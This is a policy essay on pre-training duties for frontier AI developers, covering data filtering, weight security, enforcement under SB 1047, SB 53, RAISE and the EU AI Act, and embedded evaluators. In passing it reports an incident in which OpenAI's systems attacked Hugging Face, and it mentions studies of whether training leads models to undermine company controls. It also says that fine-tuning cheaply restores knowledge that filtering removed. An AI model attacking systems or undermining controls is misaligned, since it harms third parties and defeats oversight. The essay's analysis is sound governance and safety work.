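A time horizon leaves out conditions that matter for a specific hazard. For example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon depends on what the novice already knows, which steps require practical laboratory skill, and whether anyone would notice the model's mistakes in time. The 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard, because a plan in which every step has to work requires a higher rate, while an attacker who can try a cyberattack a thousand times can succeed with a lower one.

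METR acknowledges in its template that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. For cyber offence, the template avoids this problem by defining a tier as tasks that take a median expert eight hours. A company can forecast when it will reach that tier because the trend is also measured in hours. For chemical and biological weapons, the template instead compares a new model's scores with those of earlier models that their developers had treated as possibly dangerous. It presumes that similar scores mean similar danger unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, suggests otherwise. This rule is workable for a model that exists, but before training a company would have to predict the scores, and it would still not know whether the earlier models had really been dangerous.

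## Does any rule require safeguards inside the training process?

Rules on advanced AI often require developers to secure a model's weights during training. They rarely require developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data, although including it is hard to correct later. China does require providers to filter training data, but mostly for other reasons.

### Four kinds of safeguard

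A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things. It can also protect the weights and the facilities that hold them, and test intermediate versions of the model. During reinforcement learning, it can shape the model's behaviour through its choice of tasks, scoring and monitoring. The table shows how the main rules treat each safeguard. The Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it, and SB 1047 never became law.

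| Safeguard | Required by | Optional or left to the company | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | China's national standard, for "illegal and unhealthy" content; EU AI Act, for copyright only | Code of Practice | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE |
| Protecting weights and facilities | EU AI Act, Code of Practice, SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE | – |
| Testing intermediate versions | Code of Practice, at points the company chooses; China's standard, in general terms | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE |
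| Shaping behaviour during RL | – | Code of Practice, China's standard, OpenAI's September guidelines | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE |

American legislation addresses safeguards inside training the least. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity and a working shutdown before training, but it had no provision on the content of the training data. SB 53 and RAISE require a company to describe how it protects unreleased weights and to follow that description. A company could train on a large collection of weapons manuals and still comply with SB 53, provided it had not promised in its framework to exclude them.

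China's rule has become stricter since the 2024 technical standard. The final national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Providers must filter all training data before using it, for instance with keywords, classifiers or manual spot checks. During training, they must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. They must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

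A filter that removes "illegal and unhealthy" content would probably keep a virology textbook. CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly. A separate policy document, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, proposes excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is only a proposal, but it is the most direct official statement on the subject in any of these jurisdictions.

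### What the Code of Practice asks for

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires signatories to use "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's lifecycle. These must withstand deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and must suit the way the company releases the model. The first of the Code's eight examples is filtering and cleaning the training data. Others include monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access in stages. Signatories can choose any of these or something else.

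The Code's only example of filtering concerns data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The example does not mention knowledge of weapons. Elsewhere, the Code lists reviewing training data, for example for signs of tampering, as one way to gather information about risks, but this is also optional.

The Code is more specific about security. A signatory's Security Goal must cover attacks by insiders and by outside groups not backed by a state. An appendix sets objectives for protecting unreleased weights and gives measures for each. A signatory should encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, and restrict physical access to its data centres. If it departs from a listed measure, it must use another that achieves the same objective.

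Signatories may introduce these protections in stages as the model becomes more capable, which makes sense because the weights are close to worthless on the first day of training. But a company can match its protections to the model's capabilities only if it knows what the model can do. If the company in the example tests its model every 30 days, its protections could lag behind the model's capabilities by up to a month.

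The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption probably does not cover a model that is less capable only because its training is unfinished, though the Code does not address unfinished models explicitly. The Security Goal must take account of the model's "expected capabilities", and the Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. Read literally, the exemption would cover every training run at the start, and the duty would begin only when the new model overtook the best open one, which nobody could date exactly. Even then, Article 55 would require adequate cybersecurity throughout the run.

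### What companies promise about training data

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering of their data for safety. But *Deep Ignorance* found no company that had, by August 2025, published precise details of what it removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked.

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May does not commit the company to this practice. Its section on safety mitigations commits OpenAI to reducing risks to acceptable levels before deployment but does not mention data filtering. The security section mentions training data as something to protect from theft. OpenAI's September guidelines call for checks on data and tasks, but only for reinforcement learning.

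Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes a little closer to requiring such safeguards. As a measure for AI that can automate research, Anthropic planned to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. Those problems include training data or processes that conflict with Anthropic's constitution, which publicly describes how its models should behave. Such a search could catch data that teaches a model bad goals, but it would not necessarily flag an accurate paper on making a virus more infectious.

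According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), company frameworks have become more complete but still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits, among other faults. OpenAI's framework contains no specific promise about training data for an auditor to check.

### What filtering can do

The omission matters because filtering data before training can do something that later safeguards cannot. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. They wanted to limit the models' knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a precaution, they tested the models on related knowledge that is harmless in itself.

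The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The milder version sent the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

On a test that did not let the models compare possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model in other subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after their initial training.

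Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web. Adding a second safeguard after training helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

Anthropic's own experiment, published the same month, had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtered model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Its scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model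 scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it is hard to tell how the same filter would affect a much stronger model. The team did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Results from 2026 suggest that filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, whereas earlier studies had removed whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. In both cases, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

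*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious limit to data filtering. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models, and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities, and cost only $47 to $79 in computing even in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that a single fine-tuning attack like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

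That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. The *Deep Ignorance* dataset and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contained only harmless material. Filtering therefore mainly stops people who have the model but lack the knowledge that was filtered out. It is much less effective against a well-equipped laboratory, or in a field like protein research, where the filtered data is easy to download.

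Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about as long as 15 to 20 novels. The method also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

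A developer could add this second method partway through a training run, whereas filtering can't remove what a model has already learned. Glarou and Jaggi found that, in a smaller model, starting 60% of the way through pretraining made the knowledge even harder to restore, but also weakened other abilities more.

All these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the studies tested only a few subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as a difficult case, because attacking a computer system and defending it require overlapping knowledge. The review also describes it as an open question whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data.

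Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. The Code's one example concerns a model's tendencies, which are closer to behaviour than to knowledge, so the evidence that filtering would work there is weaker.

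### Acceptable risk or a named measure?

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to reduce their risks to an acceptable level but lets them use any method that works. China's filtering rule requires a specific measure, so a provider that skips the filter breaks the standard even if its model turns out to be harmless. The Code's security rules fall between these, because a company must use the listed measures or show that its alternatives meet the same objectives.

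An outcome duty is only as strict as its definition of an acceptable outcome. CSET notes that under the Code, providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must set the criteria in advance and cannot simply relax them before a release.

Lawmakers have good reason not to name techniques, because techniques can change quickly. This one went from removing documents in August 2025 to removing tokens in January 2026 and actively suppressing knowledge that November. A law passed in 2025 might have tied companies to document filtering, which by Rathi and Radford's measure was more than 200 times weaker than the token method they described a few months later. The Code leaves room for such improvements. One of its recitals says other methods deserve wider use if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

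A good filter is also hard to specify. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the one that scored best used a large model. When they added it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. If regulators had required companies to use the classifier with the best test score, they would have chosen the wrong one. A crude rule can also do harm by removing useful biology, as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* did before that paper's classifier restored some of it.

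An outcome duty can still lead a company to filter its training data. Suppose the example company intends to publish its weights. Anyone could then delete the software that checks inputs and outputs, and train the model to stop refusing requests. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations that withstand such attacks, and under the Code appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. That standard would be difficult to meet without filtering the data, and the company would need to realise this before 1 March. Even filtering might not be enough, since Maiwald and colleagues reversed their filter with few resources, and the company might have to keep the weights private.

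If the company never planned to publish the weights, the outcome duty affects its choice of data much less. It might train on everything it can collect and find in October 2027 that the model contains far too much knowledge about dangerous viruses. Removing that knowledge at its source would mean repeating pretraining, which takes 120 days and costs $200 million. The company could instead spend a few weeks training the model to refuse and putting classifiers around it. The Code allows this cheaper solution if the remaining risk is acceptable, and for a model on the company's own servers it may well be.

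However, the classifiers would not protect a stolen copy, and a thief could undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The effect of filtering the training data would have remained in the weights. At the rate in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering would have cost about $1.7 million. The actual cost would probably have been lower, because the small classifier used for filtering takes a smaller share of the compute when the main model is larger. By October, the company can truthfully say that filtering would be disproportionately expensive. The European Commission accepted a similar argument about copyright when it excused providers of older models from retraining them.

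The Code already requires signatories to describe their training data in the Model Report, but that report isn't due until release. Lawmakers could require a company to explain, before pretraining, which dangerous subjects it had filtered out of the data and why it had kept the others. The company could still choose its own method, but it would have to consider the question while filtering was still easy.

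## Who can check these duties before training, and what follows a breach?

On 28 February 2027, the day before the example run starts, outsiders can check very little of the developer's preparation. Anyone can read its frontier AI framework, if it has published one. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, the European Commission should have its estimate of training compute. Chip orders, building permits and power contracts show roughly how much computing the company can use, but not whether a hall of 34,000 chips will train a new model or serve an old one to customers.

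Only the developer knows when the run will start, what it removed from the data, how well it protects the weights, and whether any of its engineers objected. Even whether SB 53 applies on 1 March can depend on how much compute a first-time developer intends to use, which the state can hardly establish without internal documents.

California lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this approach and how the state could make it work. It recommends increasing the supply of evaluators and making sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in company frameworks as a choice that will shape the law for years. That choice matters a great deal for training, because officials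 can check a commitment such as encrypting the weights from the first day only if the framework includes one.

Independent checkers may be hard to find. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives companies' risk summaries.

### Asking the owners of the computers

California's SB 1047 would have given the state a source of information other than the developer. Section 22604 of the enrolled text would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute, keep records for seven years, and show them to the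 attorney general on request. It would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

With these records, the attorney general could have found out about a planned run and looked for the developer's published protocol. But a company that trained in its own data centre would have had no outside operator to question it. The definition of a cluster also excluded networks capable of fewer than 10^20 operations per second. The example run averages about 1.9×10^19 operations per second, so a data centre built just for that run would fall below the threshold unless its chips worked at less than a fifth of their theoretical speed. A large cloud company's network would qualify more easily, because all its connected machines counted.

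The fine for an operator was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations. These amounts are very small for a company that might earn $300 million from the run. SB 53 contains no duty of this kind.

### Fines and court orders in the United States

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation, as Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out. The attorney general could have sought an injunction even before any harm occurred. That could have stopped the example run in February if the attorney general had known about the run and persuaded a court.

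Fines required harm or an imminent threat. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $30 million and $90 million for the example run. Theft counted as harm, so a developer might have been fined if its missing security measures let someone steal the weights, even if the thief never used them. The bill also let courts award damages and disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability.

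SB 1047's annual audits would have covered the duties that applied before training, and the auditor would have seen unredacted documents. But the bill did not require an audit before a training run. If a new developer had its first audit a year after it started training, a six-month run would have ended six months earlier. The audit could still have revealed, in time to affect the next run, that the developer had ignored its protocol.

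The penalties in SB 53 are much smaller. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. One maximum fine is a third of 1% of the example run's budget. But the state does not have to wait for harm, so the attorney general could seek a fine on 2 March from a company that had started training without a framework.

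The penalty section doesn't mention injunctions. The attorney general might be able to seek one under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. But a judge may hesitate to stop a $300 million project over a missing document. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, on top of the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement.

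No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to be public so far. The Criterion AI, a blog, relays a Reuters report from February 2026 that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building a programme for AI oversight and accountability. Bonta was also investigating xAI over sexually explicit images its chatbot had generated, a matter unrelated to preparations for training.

### Whistleblowers

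If a company starts a training run without the safeguards it promised, the state will probably learn of it only from someone inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. They can report that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. These employees can therefore report a dangerous training plan even if no rule forbids it.

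Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) says they can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees. Those remedies are weak protection for someone who might lose a well-paid job and valuable shares.

SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of critical harm. SB 53's omission of contractors is unfortunate for duties before training, because outside firms often clean data and build and guard data centres. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general publish a complaint, or a summary of it, when this served the public interest. Under SB 53, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the attorney general will publish an annual report from 2027 with anonymised, aggregated information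 about employees' reports. The public might learn that several people had complained about security, but not which company they had complained about.

New York's amended act appears to have no whistleblower section, though the state's labour law protects employees who report violations of law or serious dangers to public safety. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered people who report breaches of the act.

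### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission has an advantage over the American states because it can ask questions before it suspects a breach. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to supply documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Only the Article 91 power is useful before training. A company might refuse to answer on the ground that it is not yet a "provider", but that would be hard to argue after it had notified the Commission of its planned run.

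Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The example company, with revenue of $2 billion, would risk a fine of up to $60 million, a fifth of the cost of the run. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the act's duties, refuses access or gives misleading answers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or that it restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission could perhaps request a pause in training to reduce the risk, but only after an evaluation, which requires a partly trained model.

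These powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's requests of 24 August are the main enforcement step so far, and no fine appears to have followed by early December.

| | Maximum fine for the example company | Does a fine require harm or an imminent threat? | Can an authority stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $30 million, then $90 million | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | Perhaps, under general state law |
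| RAISE | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Perhaps, under general state law |
| EU AI Act | $60 million | No | Probably not before it starts |

### Evaluators inside the companies

No authority enforces a company's voluntary promises, so outsiders depend on the access the company grants. Until recently, companies usually let them test a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

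Companies could also control what evaluators published. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can observe models during training and follow the company's decisions about how to build them. An evaluator with this access could learn about a planned training run before it starts.

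Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this access. It gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

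Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on its first large assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including training compute. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

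METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were much better than the ones it had with OpenAI in June. But Anthropic considers some compute and training information commercially sensitive, and readers would mainly need those facts to judge preparations for a run. The public can therefore learn whether METR was satisfied or worried, but may not be able to check why.

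OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. The arrangements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give them considerable access to training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using intermediate versions of the model, records of what it did in training, and monitoring logs. OpenAI does not say whether this is the run it put on hold in August. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

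Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to undermine the company's controls. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

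The fourth organisation, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, will probably come closest to seeing the documents that should exist before a training run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks of access from early December, including to safety case documentation, so they could see whether a safety case was thorough or perfunctory. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which normally include any model still in training. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

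Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics noticed that the evaluators' actual access fell short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage an engineer from reporting that a training run is starting too soon. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

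Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, who work for a regulator with legal powers. A company could make its arrangement somewhat harder to revoke by describing it in its SB 53 framework, because ending the evaluators' access without changing the framework would then risk a fine.

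None of these evaluators has an announced right to delay a run. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee's formal powers suggest that it can halt OpenAI's work. If so, it could stop the next run because of a finding that the public never sees.

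## Should legal duties fall before training at all?

Duties before training are hard to enforce, so lawmakers need a good reason to impose them. They could instead rely on tests of the finished model, or on lawsuits after something goes wrong. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, believes that existing law, the courts and the commission can handle dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, replies that if enforcement after the fact worked, it would be hard to see why so many organisations set standards in advance, from building codes to standards for electronic products.

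Legal duties before training can be compared to the parts of a building code that a builder has to meet before pouring the foundations, which are hard to inspect or replace later. But building codes draw on a long history of collapses and fires. There is no comparable record of dangerous training runs, and much of the disagreement about early duties is over how much that matters.

### The case for early duties

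Before pretraining is the only time a developer can cheaply decide what its model will never learn. Opponents of duties before training can reply that a strict test before release would have the same effect, because a company that expected to fail it would filter its data in advance. The test would have that effect only if the company believed that an authority would refuse to allow the release of a finished model, even if the company argued that retraining would be disproportionate.

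The risk of theft justifies a duty only once the weights are worth stealing, some way into training, but a company cannot build secure facilities in the week when that happens. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Other coverage of the same essay described a six-week delay to a release, but Lotz specifies pretraining. If Lotz is right, Anthropic made security a condition for starting pretraining, and did not need a precise forecast of the model's abilities.

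The remaining argument is financial: a developer that has paid for most of a run has a reason to finish it, even if it is entirely rational. Suppose the finished model would be worth $400 million to the example company, and the company saves whatever it has not yet spent if it stops. On 28 February, going ahead is worth $100 million. On 29 April, with $200 million left to spend, it is worth $200 million, and by 27 August it is worth the full $400 million. If the company learns in February that the model will probably cost it $150 million in damages and fines, it will cancel the run, but if it learns this in April, it will continue.

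By the same reasoning, a duty that applies the day before training could come too late. If the company has reserved 34,000 chips for six months and cannot resell the time, it has already committed most of the money, so the duty would need to apply when it orders the chips. In practice, though, the company could usually use the chips for other work. OpenAI did stop in the middle of training in 2026, but pausing for a few weeks is much easier than abandoning a model.

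*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument. Karpf thinks technology develops wherever the money is, and that a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes. He notes that Anthropic was winning this race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Even a sincere executive in that position is a poor judge of whether the company's own training run should go ahead.

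### The case for waiting

Opponents of early duties can point out that nobody yet knows what the hazard is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which favours preparing for dangerous abilities, acknowledges that it is hard to know whether future models will help people use weapons of mass destruction. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) also concedes that the right policies were difficult to design, even if governments had been willing to act, because nobody knew exactly what form AI's radical effects would take. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips.

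Waiting also carries risk. An analysis of a draft of SB 53 for the California Legislature quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities improve suddenly. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, so legislators who wait until the hazard is plain will probably finish long after it arrives.

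Whether a legal duty should apply before training depends on the duty. Good data-centre security is useful whether the model turns out to be good at hacking, biology or neither. A law that lists the scientific papers a model may not be trained on addresses one particular danger, which may not materialise. The governor's demand for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 is therefore a much stronger objection to such a law.

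Compute is a poor proxy for danger, as earlier sections explained, but how much this matters depends partly on what the law requires. If only two of twenty training runs above a threshold produce dangerous models, a notification rule makes eighteen companies fill in a form unnecessarily. A licensing rule with 90-day reviews delays eighteen harmless projects by a combined total of almost four and a half years. A crude threshold is therefore good enough for deciding whom to ask for information, but not for deciding who may proceed. Neither rule would catch a dangerous model below the threshold.

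Any measure that replaces compute also has to be usable before training. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The attorney general would have had to consider whether companies could tell before training that the law covered them, how simple that was to determine, and whether outsiders could verify it. A measure of dangerous ability would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but it would do badly on all these criteria.

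Another objection is that a safety plan written without evidence will become a formality. OpenAI still treats rigorous safety cases for reinforcement learning as a long-term aim, even though there is already a model to examine at that stage. A safety case written before pretraining would rest on even less evidence.

However, a plan can be valuable because the company writes it before seeing the results. If the example company commits in February to stop when an intermediate model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, it cannot quietly choose a more convenient limit in June. Scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment for the same reason. The plan needs a measurable limit and a consequence for reaching it, but the company does not need to predict that the model will reach it. A plan without a limit and a consequence is probably just paperwork, and one that the company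 can rewrite during the run is not much more useful.

Finally, delay postpones the benefits of new models. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes OpenAI's hopes for new medicines and help with long-standing scientific problems. Delay can also postpone safety research on the newest models. It can set a company behind its competitors too, mainly if that company waits alone. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that delayed every company equally would leave their order unchanged.

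Most early duties need not delay training, because developers plan large training runs for months and can prepare documents and defences meanwhile. A duty causes delay if a company has to wait for someone's answer, or if its safeguards are not ready, in which case delay is the purpose of the rule. The objection about delay is therefore much stronger against licences than against the other designs.

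### Four designs on the day before training

The table shows what each design would require of the example company on 28 February 2027.

| Design | What must exist on 28 February | Does the company have to wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator's approval of this run | Yes |
| Written plan | A finished protocol for this model | No |
| Notification | An estimate of compute, already sent to an authority | No |
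| Duties on the company as a whole | Security, policies and responsible staff covering all its models | No |

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments needed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and some way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. *Certified Safe* later worked out what an authorisation for a single training run might contain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies a similar idea to one central project to build artificial general intelligence. Under its proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models, and the project would have to make a safety case at each checkpoint.

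A board that supervises one project can learn it thoroughly, but a regulator that has to treat several competing companies equally needs published standards, and almost none exist for training. If the regulator took 90 days to review the example company's plan of 1 January, training would start on 1 April, a month late. If the chips stood idle, the delay would cost about $52 million at the run's average rate. The review would let the regulator refuse a run before the company had spent $300 million on it, but the regulator would need some criteria for refusal.

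American politicians have so far avoided imposing legal duties before training. Amodei now comes closer with an outline for federal legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last two would restrict training most, because the risk assessments that Anthropic has long supported concern commercially released models.

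A written plan requires less of the state. SB 1047 would have allowed the example company to finish its plan on 28 February and start training the next morning. The plan's effect depends almost entirely on whether it contains limits that would stop the run.

Notification is the least demanding duty. Under the EU's rule, the company would have sent its estimate by 15 January, giving the AI Office at least 44 days to ask questions before training began. A notice alone protects nobody, but without one an authority may not know there is a training run to ask about.

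The fourth design would apply frontier rules to companies with certain characteristics, such as very large spending on AI research, rather than to models above a compute threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. An established developer would have nothing new to do on 28 February, because its security, policies and reporting channels would already have to be in place.

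This avoids several problems that earlier sections described. The duties would not depend on when a training run officially began, or whether a company extended it with more reinforcement learning. They could also cover a model that was never released outside the company. Later American laws and bills have adopted part of the idea by adding tests of revenue or spending to their compute thresholds. Lehane wants something similar, with federal requirements for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and none for start-ups, although he also wants the rules to depend on capabilities.

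A rule that applies only to large companies has an obvious gap: it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. To address this, the July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to warn the legislature if less well-resourced developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, but extending the definition of a large developer to cover them would have required a new law. Such a rule also does not alert the regulator to an unusual training run. If a developer with an excellent security department were about to train a model ten times larger than its last, the regulator would have no particular reason to contact it.

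For that reason, duties on the company work best together with notification of each large run. The company would keep its facilities secure and set a policy for handling dangerous data, and the authority would know from each notice when to check. Neither duty depends on knowing what the new model will be able to do. The case for a licence will be stronger if regulators develop standards that a plan could clearly fail.

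### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something between a licence and a voluntary promise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to the passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

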